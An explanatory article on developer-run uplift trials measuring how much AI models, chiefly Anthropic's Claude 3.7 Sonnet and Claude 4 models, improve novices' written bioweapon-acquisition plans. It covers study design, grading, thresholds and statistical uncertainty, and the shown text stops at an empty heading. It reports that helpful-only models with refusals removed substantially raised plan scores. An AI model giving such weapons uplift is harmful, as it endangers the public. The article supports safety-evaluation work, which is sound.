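# Developer-run trials of AI help with planning bioweapons acquisition, 2025

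## What is a bioweapons acquisition uplift trial?

A bioweapons acquisition uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves a person's written plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, run these trials to judge whether a new model would give dangerous help to someone who would make little progress without it. Participants only write plans and do not build or obtain anything.

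Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one such trial. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions.) Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to draft an acquisition plan, an end-to-end account of how a hypothetical adversary would get a weapon. The control group had only ordinary internet resources, while the assisted group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, and the participants who had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

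Uplift is the improvement that comes from having the model. The uplift multiple is the assisted group's average divided by the control group's, and Anthropic reported it as 2.53×. Every participant, with or without Claude, still made critical failures, which are errors that would make the plan fail in reality.

### Why developers test people as well as models

Quizzing the model is much cheaper than running a trial. Developers do this often, but models now score too well for the results to be informative. On a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, human experts average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of the two Claude 4 models, had already beaten that score, so Anthropic considered the test no longer informative by the time it evaluated Opus 4. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually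 measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that public benchmarks saturate quickly and that their implications for biological risk are uncertain.

Deloitte wrote another quiz, with 33 questions on biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of them, one fewer than its predecessor, although it did better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's other biology tests. Anthropic blamed unreliable human grading. But even a perfectly graded quiz would not show whether a person could use the answers.

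Anthropic set two conditions for a better test in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). The test should involve real people in something close to the feared situation, and it should compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. OpenAI had already argued for both in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). It said that people often get better information out of a model than a fixed list of questions does, because they adjust their prompts, correct the model's mistakes and follow up.

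The control group matters because much of the relevant information is public. If people with a model score 60% on their plans and people with a search engine also score 60%, the model has added nothing, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

### Why the safeguards come off

Developers train their commercial models to refuse harmful requests, so the results of a trial with such a model would depend on both how much the model can help and how reliably it refuses. To measure only how much the model can help, Anthropic uses a helpful-only model where it can, which is a version without the training to refuse.

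Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, which ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, contains the reasoning. Anthropic tells its testers to assume that users may get past the refusals and that thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Either event would give the wrong people access to the model's full ability. A trial with a helpful-only model therefore estimates something closer to a bad case than to what an ordinary customer would encounter.

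A helpful-only model's score is not strictly an upper limit, though. On one virology evaluation in the Anthropic system card, the final models, which had safety training, outscored the helpful-only versions. Anthropic therefore included the scores of every version it had tested in the report to its decision-makers.

### The policy that the trials served

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, arranges those measures in rising tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each tier covers both deployment (how people can use the model) and security (how hard the model is to steal).

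ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models when that version appeared. It included a usage policy, training to refuse, automated detection of misuse, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make deployed models withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to protect their weights against non-state attackers such as criminal hackers and terrorist organisations. Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 would involve.

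A model moves up a tier when it reaches a capability threshold. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the policy calls for ASL-3 once a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model would reach the next threshold, for which Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, if it could substantially increase what moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams can do, for instance through novel weapons design or much faster development. Anthropic added this second threshold in version 2.1 of the policy, after it had released Claude Sonnet 3.7. A trial with novices helps to assess whether a model has reached the first threshold but gives very little information about the second.

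According to the system card, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with tools available in 2023, which gives "significantly" a point of comparison. The fixed date matters because, if the company compared each model only with the previous one, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single increase looking significant. An internet-only control group is a rough substitute for the 2023 baseline, because the web had changed by 2025.

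The policy also puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which must show that a model falls far enough below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. According to a footnote, there could be a long period in which Anthropic cannot show this even for models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold. Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution.

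Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of test. A rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold. It can be fairly easy, because a model that fails an easy task probably lacks the harder skill too, but a pass proves little. A rule-in test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, so it needs a higher bar and consistent success on realistic work. One of the 2025 virology evaluations served both purposes. A score under 50% ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, a score over 80% counted towards showing that it had, and anything in between called for more evidence.

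Anthropic names human uplift trials as the typical rule-in test because they are realistic and laborious. Yet in 2025 it used the acquisition trial mainly to see whether it could still rule out ASL-3. A company using a trial to clear a model has to worry that it understates uplift, whereas exaggeration is the concern when the aim is to establish danger.

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The company now describes recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, but the older vocabulary is the one that fits the 2025 trials.

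### RAND and OpenAI ran the first trials

RAND, an American research organisation, used this design before Anthropic did. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's study, which used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had a different unnamed model. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. This task was broader than Anthropic's, which stopped at acquisition.

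Four biologists and four security experts marked the plans on a nine-point scale, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then marked the plans again. Each plan got one mark for biological feasibility, *b*, and one for operational feasibility, *o*. The overall viability score was the geometric mean of the two, √(*b* × *o*), which is lower than an ordinary average when the marks differ. For example, marks of 9 and 1 give a score of 3 instead of 5.

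Teams with a model averaged 3.30, while teams without one averaged 3.52. This 0.22-point difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). No plan scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

RAND's study of twelve teams had a null result. Its published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. As an uplift multiple, the central estimate is 0.94× and the top of the interval is about 1.2×. These conversions are loose, because RAND's scale starts at 1 and measures something different from Anthropic's rubric. Still, the result counts against a doubling of scores with those models under those conditions, though the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

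One of the two models in RAND's study refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web, and one team said that it "defaulted to using Google instead". The other model answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND's result therefore cannot show whether a model lacked useful information or refused to provide it. Testing a helpful-only model removes that ambiguity.

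Three extra teams also had a model to help them. Two of them, with little background in either biology or language models, produced the worst and third-worst of all fifteen plans. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, produced the best. However, only half as many experts scored that plan, and it was not included in the meeting after which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also concluded from the chat logs that the team owed its score more to its own reading than to the model. They judged that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model, which is a problem for any trial with only a few people on each side.

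OpenAI published a larger trial of GPT-4 in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. Each person completed five separate tasks rather than an open-ended plan, so that graders could mark the answers against known correct ones. Sessions lasted at most five hours. The human graders did not know who had used the model.

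On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the effect as at most a mild uplift. It also cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how people write things down. This problem can affect any trial that grades written work, because models produce long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

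In OpenAI's trial, only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing, so their larger gains over beginners may be due to the missing safeguards, their expertise or both. OpenAI listed that research version among the possible reasons its findings leaned further towards uplift than RAND's, along with the larger sample, the different rubric, the shorter tasks and the use of individuals instead of teams.

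Neither study settled the question, and Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that their conclusions might be overstated. Mouton and colleagues had warned that they had not measured how far the models of the day were from being useful, and had advised watching later ones. Anthropic followed that advice in a September 2025 post. It called its own results an important update to the 2023 finding because frontier models had become substantially better by mid-2025, and said that these models now showed "clearer warning signs" of contributing to biological risk.

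Better models could plausibly explain the difference, but the trials also differed in other ways. Only RAND's teams had to deal with refusals. RAND mostly used researchers with relevant experience and gave them seven weeks, whereas Anthropic gave novices two days, and people with less knowledge and time may have more to gain from an assistant. Anthropic's trials of early 2025 allowed a comparison between successive Claude models on the same task, which isolates the effect of the model much better.

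## How did Anthropic run its trials in early 2025, and what did they find?

Anthropic ran the acquisition trial twice in the first half of 2025, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Between the two rounds, Anthropic changed where it found participants, and Deloitte changed its grading rubric, so a difference between the February and May results may not be due to the models.

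### Recruitment

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes February trials with Anthropic employees and with outside participants from Sepal AI, a company that supplies AI developers with people to test and train their models. Each pool had its own control group and assisted group, so Anthropic could compare the two groups within each pool. In May, Anthropic hired outside participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, a recruitment company, and reported no results from employees.

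Using employees as participants is convenient but can distort the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and they interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Staff at an AI company may have more technical skill than many of the attackers they stand in for. They may also know one another, and if someone in the assisted group shares information with a colleague in the control group, the measured uplift shrinks because the control group has indirectly received AI help. Skill with chatbots could instead increase the measured uplift, since practised users probably get more out of Claude than beginners do.

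Anthropic called its participants novices but did not define the term. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) comes closest to a definition, describing a related trial of a safeguarded model in which participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics but no biology experience. If Anthropic applied the same criteria in the main trials, its participants reasonably matched the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in the ASL-3 threshold.

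McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers define "novice", explain how they recruited participants, and describe participants' ages, education and previous experience with chemistry or biology. Anthropic published almost none of this for the February and May trials. The standard came out in August 2025, after both trials, but its guidance on uplift studies refers to established guidelines for clinical trials. Publishing participants' ages and degrees also seems unlikely to help an attacker.

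Anthropic did not publish what it paid participants or whether good plans earned a bonus. McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives can dramatically affect performance, and real attackers may be highly motivated. Low motivation among participants would probably exaggerate uplift, because someone with a chatbot can produce a passable plan without much effort, while someone with a search engine has to read, compare sources and write everything up.

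### Allocation to groups

In May, each group had 8 to 10 people. Anthropic compared both models with a single control average, which suggests three groups and 24 to 30 participants in total. Anthropic did not publish group sizes for February, but its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes those trials as small.

Anthropic called the trials controlled but did not say how it decided which participants got Claude. The usual method is random allocation, which OpenAI had used. It prevents organisers from putting more capable or motivated people in one group, even by accident. Without knowing Anthropic's method, readers cannot tell whether the groups were comparable at the start.

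Even random allocation can produce uneven groups when the groups are this small. In a group of eight, replacing one person who scores 50% with one who scores 90% raises the average by five percentage points. A short test before the trial, or a questionnaire about education and experience with AI, would have let Anthropic check for such differences. Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues suggested collecting such data, but Anthropic reported none.

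### Which versions of Claude participants used

During training, developers save versions of a model, called snapshots. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only models, two candidates for release and the final model. Automated tests are easy to repeat on each snapshot, but an uplift trial takes a new group of people and another two days, so Anthropic did not repeat the February trials on the final model.

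Anthropic instead checked that the final model's scores on all the automated tests were similar to those of the snapshot that participants had used. This check is sensible but indirect, since similar automated scores don't guarantee similar uplift.

Anthropic's two accounts of the February models do not quite match. In the system card, Anthropic said that the assisted group had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with safeguards removed. In its March 2025 post, it said that the Sepal AI participants had two preview versions, only one of which it identified as helpful-only. The employees had either a different preview version or the version of the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was publicly available at the time.

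If some participants had a version that could still refuse, the February scores would understate what a helpful-only model could do. Anthropic did not say whether the model refused any participant's requests in February.

Anthropic's May score for Claude Sonnet 4 came from an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model, so it probably understates the released model's uplift. Anthropic called these results initial and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change its decision about the model.

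### The time limit and the tools

In February, participants had 12 hours over two days to write their plans. In May, they had up to two days, but Anthropic did not give the number of hours.

A short trial is practical before a release, but McCaslin and colleagues note that AI's effect on learning could be very different over weeks or months. With more time, the control group might find much of what Claude had told the others on the first day, which would reduce the uplift. The assisted group might also improve by asking follow-up questions and correcting earlier mistakes. A two-day trial cannot show which effect would be larger.

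Participants could use any software they liked. Anthropic gave no guidance on choosing or using tools, so the results reflect what people worked out for themselves. In May, assisted participants could also use two features of Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai: extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, and Research, which lets it gather information from many sources.

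Anthropic also used extended thinking when it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it mentioned the Research feature only for the May trial. Some of the improvement since February could therefore come from Research rather than the underlying model. Research is unlikely to explain the gap between the two Claude 4 models, because Anthropic listed the same features for both.

The control group had "basic internet resources", and Anthropic did not explain what that phrase excluded. McCaslin and colleagues point out that by 2025, search engines were building AI into their results and websites were carrying more AI-generated text. In a two-day trial, people in the control group can also use a commercial chatbot at home on the evening between sessions. Either kind of AI help would raise the control group's scores and make Claude's contribution look smaller. Anthropic published nothing about blocking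 AI tools or checking whether people had used them.

### How Deloitte graded the plans

Deloitte's rubric covered the key steps of acquisition. Anthropic said the score measured how close a participant's plan came to a working solution, so graders could give partial credit to a plan that would not work.

In February, Anthropic said it had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

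Anthropic has not published the rubric. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of what makes a plan correct would help someone trying to write one. Epoch AI accepted that reason in part but doubted that it explained every omission. For example, Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, so readers have to assume from the percentages that it is 0 to 100.

Anthropic also did not say whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude. OpenAI had hidden the equivalent information from its own graders. This practice, known as blinding, helps prevent graders' expectations that AI-assisted work will be better or worse from affecting their scores. It would not have fully solved the problem, because experts may recognise a chatbot's style. Deloitte's specialists also questioned Claude at length in a separate exercise, and any who also graded plans would have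 known what its answers looked like.

The reporting template from McCaslin and colleagues includes questions about blinding, the number of graders for each answer, and how often they agreed. Anthropic did not report any of this for the uplift trials. Grader agreement is a particular concern because Anthropic had already blamed inconsistent human grading for odd results on its bioweapons quiz. McCaslin and colleagues cited the Claude 4 trial as an example of a test that can provide valuable information but is less valuable if outsiders cannot examine the method.

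### The scores

The table gives Anthropic's published averages and uplift multiples for both rounds. The figure after each ± shows how much the scores varied or how uncertain the average is.

| Round | Participants | Model | Rubric | Control group | Assisted group | Uplift multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sepal AI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (variant) | Original | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1× |
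| February 2025 | Anthropic employees | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (variant) | Original | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1× |
| February 2025, rescored | Not stated | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Updated | Not published | Not published | 1.53× |
| May 2025 | Sepal AI and Mercor | Claude Sonnet 4 (earlier snapshot) | Updated | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| May 2025 | Sepal AI and Mercor | Claude Opus 4 | Updated | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

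In February, Claude roughly doubled the average score in both pools. The employees scored a little higher than the Sepal AI participants both with and without Claude, but the uplift multiples were almost identical (57 ÷ 27 = 2.11 for employees and 50 ÷ 24 = 2.08 for Sepal AI participants). This is some evidence that the result did not depend on using Anthropic's own staff, though it is weakened by the fact that the two pools used different versions of Claude.

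Anthropic reported only one individual score from February, an employee's 91%, which was 34 points above the average for employees with Claude. In both pools, the ± figure for the assisted group was more than twice the figure for the control group, so access to Claude seems to have helped some people much more than others. Without the other individual scores, readers can't tell whether most people improved or a few excellent plans raised the average.

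The February round also included people with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that the two models performed comparably, and later said that groups with either model "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet. The February uplift was therefore not unique to the new model. Anthropic also noted that 2.1× was below 2.8×, the limit it considered acceptable, and it associated significant additional risk with 5×.

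In May, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17 points more than the control group on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 38 points more. This is the best comparison between models in either round, because Anthropic reported the same task, time limit and control group for both. Its main flaw is that participants used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap was probably wider than it would have been between the released models.

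Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar, but it could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because that model's result was too close to the bar.

### Why 2.1× and 2.53× are not comparable

The original uplift figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 2.1×, is not directly comparable with those for Claude Opus 4 (2.53×) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70×), because Deloitte had updated the rubric. Anthropic reported in May that uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 1.53× under the updated rubric. Comparing the original figures therefore understates the increase with Claude Opus 4 and makes Claude Sonnet 4 look less helpful than the model it replaced.

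On the updated rubric, participants therefore scored 1.53 times as high as the control group with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4. These figures make Claude Sonnet 4 a small improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 a much larger improvement than the original figures suggested.

Anthropic did not explain what Deloitte had changed or publish the new averages behind the 1.53×. Without those averages, readers cannot tell whether the uplift multiple fell because the assisted group scored lower, the control group scored higher, or both. If the control average had stayed at about 25%, the assisted average would have dropped to about 38%. If the assisted average had stayed between 50% and 57%, the control average would have risen to between 33% and 37%.

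The May results fit the first explanation better. The May control group averaged 25% on the updated rubric, close to the 24% and 27% that the February control groups scored on the original one. Deloitte may therefore have become stricter mainly about the plans that people wrote with Claude, perhaps by giving less credit for detail that was plausible but wrong. This is only a guess, because the May control group was made up of different people.

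The new rubric cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift multiple by more than a quarter, from 2.1× to 1.53×, although neither the model nor the work people had done with it in February had changed. That drop is over three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 on the updated rubric. Any comparison with a later trial therefore needs the same rubric, or at least a set of old plans that graders have marked again.

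The two rounds used the same rubric but differed in other ways. The May participants had Research, and some of them came through a different company. The February results may include employees; Anthropic did not say whether the 1.53× covers the Sepal AI participants, the employees or both. The rise from 1.53× to 2.53× is still good evidence that Claude Opus 4 helped more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, but part of the rise could come from these other differences.

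### Critical failures

Every plan in both rounds had at least one critical failure. Anthropic wrote that this was true "even in the model-assisted group" in the February round, so the plan by the employee who scored 91% would also have failed.

A plan can score highly and still contain a critical failure because the rubric gives credit for partial success. For example, if a project has ten essential steps and a plan gets nine of them right, a grader who weights the steps equally would give the plan 90%, but the project would still fail. (This example is simplified and doesn't describe Deloitte's rubric.) The average score therefore shows how much of a plan was good, but judging whether it would have worked requires looking at the critical failures.

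No plan in either group was free of critical failures, so an uplift multiple based on that stricter standard would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The number of critical failures in each plan is more informative. In September 2025, Anthropic said that participants with the Claude 4 models had written plans with "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group.

Anthropic presented the critical failures in a chart but gave no averages in the text of either publication. It also did not explain how serious the remaining failures were. A plan could fail because of one error that a competent adviser could correct in a sentence, or because of several that would each need months of expert work. Outside the trial, someone might also find and correct an error later, but participants could not do so after their two days ended.

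Deloitte's separate tests of the models give some support to the finding. Its experts questioned each model directly for three days and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made critical errors that would have prevented success in the real world. According to Anthropic, they found that both Claude 4 models still made errors that would have stopped "many actors". Some of the failures in the plans could therefore have come from Claude's mistakes, and others from participants who misunderstood good advice or did not ask the right question. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of these causes.

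No one produced a workable plan, which is reassuring, but the groups were too small to show that success would be rare. If none of 8 to 10 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% to 31% at the 95% confidence level. Only a much larger trial could rule out a success rate of a few per cent, which could still matter for a weapon capable of causing a pandemic.

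## How much weight can the uplift multiples bear?

When Anthropic judged the May multiples, it held that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's 2.53× was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to 2.8× to rule out ASL-3. That caution was reasonable because, with only 8 to 10 people in each group, the same model could easily have produced a multiple above 2.8×.

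### Where the thresholds came from

Anthropic published two sets of thresholds for the February trials. It pre-registered the first set, 80% (a sign of ASL-3 capabilities) and 50%. The second set, multiples of 5× and 2.8×, came from what Anthropic called "further threat analysis", and it did not say whether it chose them before or after the trials.

Pre-registration makes it harder for a company to change the pass mark after seeing the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they registered their interpretation of a test in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Anthropic did not say where it had registered the 80% figure, and it relied on the 2.8× threshold instead when it explained why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was acceptable.

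The two sets of thresholds can lead to different conclusions. If the control group averaged 25% and a model's users averaged 85%, the result would pass the pre-registered threshold of 80%, indicating ASL-3 capabilities. But the multiple would be 3.4×, which is between 2.8× and 5×, a range that Anthropic did not explain. The choice made no difference in February, because the assisted averages of 50% and 57% were far below 80% and both multiples were below 2.8×.

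The threat analysis is not public. Anthropic has said that it estimates how often attackers would succeed from start to finish, with and without an AI model, and that it relies on a probabilistic model, which combines uncertain estimates, to translate test results into real-world uplift. It has not published this calculation or said whether the two thresholds came from it. Anthropic considers some of its CBRN thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, although it shares its complete assessment with the outside organisations that test its models.

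A multiple is a natural unit for such an analysis. If the number of attempts and the harm from each success stay the same, making attackers 2.8 times as likely to succeed makes the expected harm 2.8 times as large. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the initial risk, and Anthropic has not published its estimate of that risk.

Other developers gave outsiders even less to check. Epoch AI found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear risk thresholds for any of their individual evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a consensus threshold without numbers: a model that significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other baseline resources.

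Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety claims, called the thresholds in Anthropic's uplift trial "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He also objected that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant. "Absurd" is fair for the 5× threshold, which the trial could not have reached if scores stopped at 100%, but it is harder to justify for the 2.8× threshold, which the trial could have reached.

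### Whether the thresholds were conservative

Anthropic's threat analysis concerned a "real-world" uplift trial. Anthropic considered a trial that ends with a written plan a substantially weaker proxy, because it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It still adopted similar thresholds for the written trial and described this as conservative. The reasoning seems to be that a model can improve a document more easily than an actual attempt. If so, 2.8× in the written trial would correspond to less than 2.8× in reality, and the written trial would reach the threshold before real-world uplift did.

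This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a rubric gives partial credit while a real attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose success depends on two independent steps, and a model raises the chance of getting each right from 25% to 63%. The chance of getting both right rises from about 6% to about 40%, which is 6.4×. With a third step, the multiple would be 16×. This example is simplified and doesn't model any real attack, but it shows how a modest improvement on each step can become a large improvement in the overall success rate.

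The Frontier Model Forum cautions that better information may not be enough to overcome practical requirements such as access to a laboratory. Such obstacles lower the absolute risk, which is a good reason not to read 2.53× as a forecast, but they do not necessarily lower the multiple. If an obstacle halves the chance of success both with and without Claude, the ratio stays the same.

The multiple would shrink if errors in a plan mattered less in practice, for instance because people noticed and corrected them. Anthropic's thresholds were therefore conservative if most errors are easy to correct, but possibly lenient if several must be avoided at once. Anthropic did not publish enough to show which is closer to the truth.

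### The ceiling on the multiple

If scores run from 0 to 100%, the control group's average limits how large the uplift multiple can be. With a control average of 25%, even perfect scores from every assisted participant would give only 4×. Epoch AI pointed out that 5× would require an average of 125%. It acknowledged that the rubric might permit scores above 100%, but nothing else in the published results suggests this.

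The February trials were also capped below 5×, because control averages of 24% and 27% allowed multiples of at most 4.2× and 3.7×. A 5× result requires a control average of 20% or less, and at exactly 20% every assisted plan would have to be perfect. The trials therefore could not have shown significant additional risk by the 5× standard, however capable the model was. This matters less for a test that Anthropic was mainly using to rule out ASL-3, but it means the gap between 2.53× and 5× is not reassuring.

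The 2.8× threshold was reachable. With a control average of 25%, it required an assisted average of 70%, seven points above the average for participants with Claude Opus 4.

The 2.8× threshold would be unreachable, however, if the control group averaged more than about 36%, because even perfect assisted plans would fall short of it. Every model would then pass. This could happen as ordinary search engines improve or as more control participants get help from AI. Anthropic's policy of comparing models with the tools of 2023 should prevent this drift, but its control groups used the internet of 2025. A fixed threshold for the multiple therefore also needs a limit on the control score, or the test can become easier to pass without the model becoming any safer.

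In May, Anthropic gave "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative to the 5× threshold. It did not define "raw uplift", which has at least three possible meanings.

The most obvious reading is a difference of 0.8, or 80 percentage points, between the two groups. With a control average of 25%, the assisted average would have to be 105%, and 5× would also put it above 100%.

Epoch AI suggested that raw uplift might be the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the assisted group's average, although it found this definition less natural. Under this definition, a 5× multiple gives a raw uplift of exactly 0.8 (1 − 1/5), so the two thresholds would be equivalent. Claude Opus 4's raw uplift was then 0.60, and the highest possible value was 0.75.

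The phrase could also refer loosely to the assisted group's raw score. An average of 0.8 would then be the same 80% that Anthropic had pre-registered in February, and participants could have reached the upper threshold only on this reading. Epoch AI's formula fits the word "uplift" better, and its exact match with 5× is unlikely to be a coincidence. The choice matters because Claude Opus 4 was 17 points below the threshold if it refers to the raw score, while no model could have reached it on the other readings.

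### Why the control group matters so much

The multiple is the AI-assisted group's average divided by the control group's average, so a small change in the control average has a large effect on it. If participants with Claude Opus 4 had still averaged 63% but the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the multiple would have been 2.8×.

In a control group of nine, one person could make that difference. Replacing someone who scored 45% with someone who scored 22.5% lowers the group's average by 2.5 points. Reaching 2.8× by raising the assisted group's average instead would take seven more points on average, or 63 points in total across nine people.

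The table shows what happens to the multiple and its limits if the assisted average stays at 63% and only the control average changes.

| Control average | Multiple with assisted average of 63% | Highest possible multiple | Assisted average needed for 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.15× | 5.0× | 56% |
| 22.5% | 2.80× | 4.4× | 63% |
| 25% (May result) | 2.52× | 4.0× | 70% |
| 27% | 2.33× | 3.7× | 76% |
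| 30% | 2.10× | 3.3× | 84% |

(Dividing the rounded averages gives 2.52×. Anthropic's 2.53× presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

The control averages in the table span ten points, less than the ±13 points Anthropic reported for the control average. Across that range, the uplift multiple for the same performance with Claude falls from clearly above the 2.8× threshold to well below it. Anything that affects how people perform without Claude, such as their motivation, education or use of other AI tools, can therefore change the conclusion about Claude.

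### The statistical uncertainty

Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the multiples. The ranges below are independent estimates from its rounded averages, and they depend on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic did not say. "25% ± 13%" could describe any of the following:

- the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied;
- a 95% confidence interval for the average, running from 12% to 38%;
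- the standard error, which measures how far the average itself would typically vary from one trial to the next.

The calculation uses the logarithm of the multiple, because ratios are lopsided: 0.5× and 2× are equally far from "no effect", although one is 0.5 away from 1× and the other is 1 away. For the logarithm, the standard error is approximately

√[(SE of assisted average ÷ assisted average)² + (SE of control average ÷ control average)²].

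If ±13 is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the 2.52× uplift is about 1.75× to 3.6×. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points, which is 6.9% of the assisted average and 17.3% of the control average. Combining these gives a standard error of √(0.069² + 0.173²) = 0.186 for the logarithm of the ratio. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.366, in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying 2.52 by 1.44.

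The same method gives the other ranges in the table. The last column shows the uncertainty in the plain difference between participants with Claude Opus 4 and the control group.

| Meaning of the ± figure | Claude Opus 4 multiple | Claude Sonnet 4 multiple | Claude Opus 4 lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.75–3.6× | 1.1–2.5× | 26–50 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4–4.4× | 0.9–3.0× | 20–56 |
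| Standard error | 0.8–7.5× | 0.5–5.3× | 2–74 |

All three ranges for Claude Opus 4 include 2.8×. If the true multiple had been 2.8×, a trial of this size would have given 2.52× or less about three times in ten, even on the most favourable assumption about the ± figures. The result therefore did not justify declaring the model safely below the threshold.

The widest range is very unlikely to be right. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points means that individual scores had a standard deviation of 39 points. For a group averaging 25%, this would require an extreme split, such as two people scoring 94% and seven scoring about 5%. Two novices with only the internet are unlikely to have written nearly perfect plans while the other seven got almost nothing right.

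That leaves a range of 1.75× to 3.6× or 1.4× to 4.4×. Both exclude 1×, so there is good evidence that access to Claude Opus 4 improved the plans. Both also exclude 5×, but that is uninformative because the scores have a ceiling.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the conclusion depends on which of those two meanings is correct. If ±11 is a standard deviation, the whole range is below the 2.8× threshold, which supports Anthropic's decision to rule out ASL-3. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the top of the range is 3.0×, and the trial alone does not quite rule out a multiple above the threshold. A one-sentence definition of the ± sign would have settled this without revealing anything dangerous.

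Anthropic had stronger evidence for ranking Claude Opus 4 above the earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 than for placing either model's uplift above or below 2.8×. Participants with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as those with Sonnet 4, a ratio that doesn't depend on the control group's scores. Its 95% range is 1.2× to 1.9× if the ± figures are standard deviations and 1.1× to 2.1× if they are confidence intervals, and both ranges exclude 1×.

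These ranges account only for chance differences in who ended up in each group. They do not include disagreement between graders, differences between model snapshots, the effect of the rubric change, or any imbalance from how Anthropic assigned people to groups. The formula is also approximate for groups this small, and a stricter version would widen the ranges slightly.

### How large a trial would need to be

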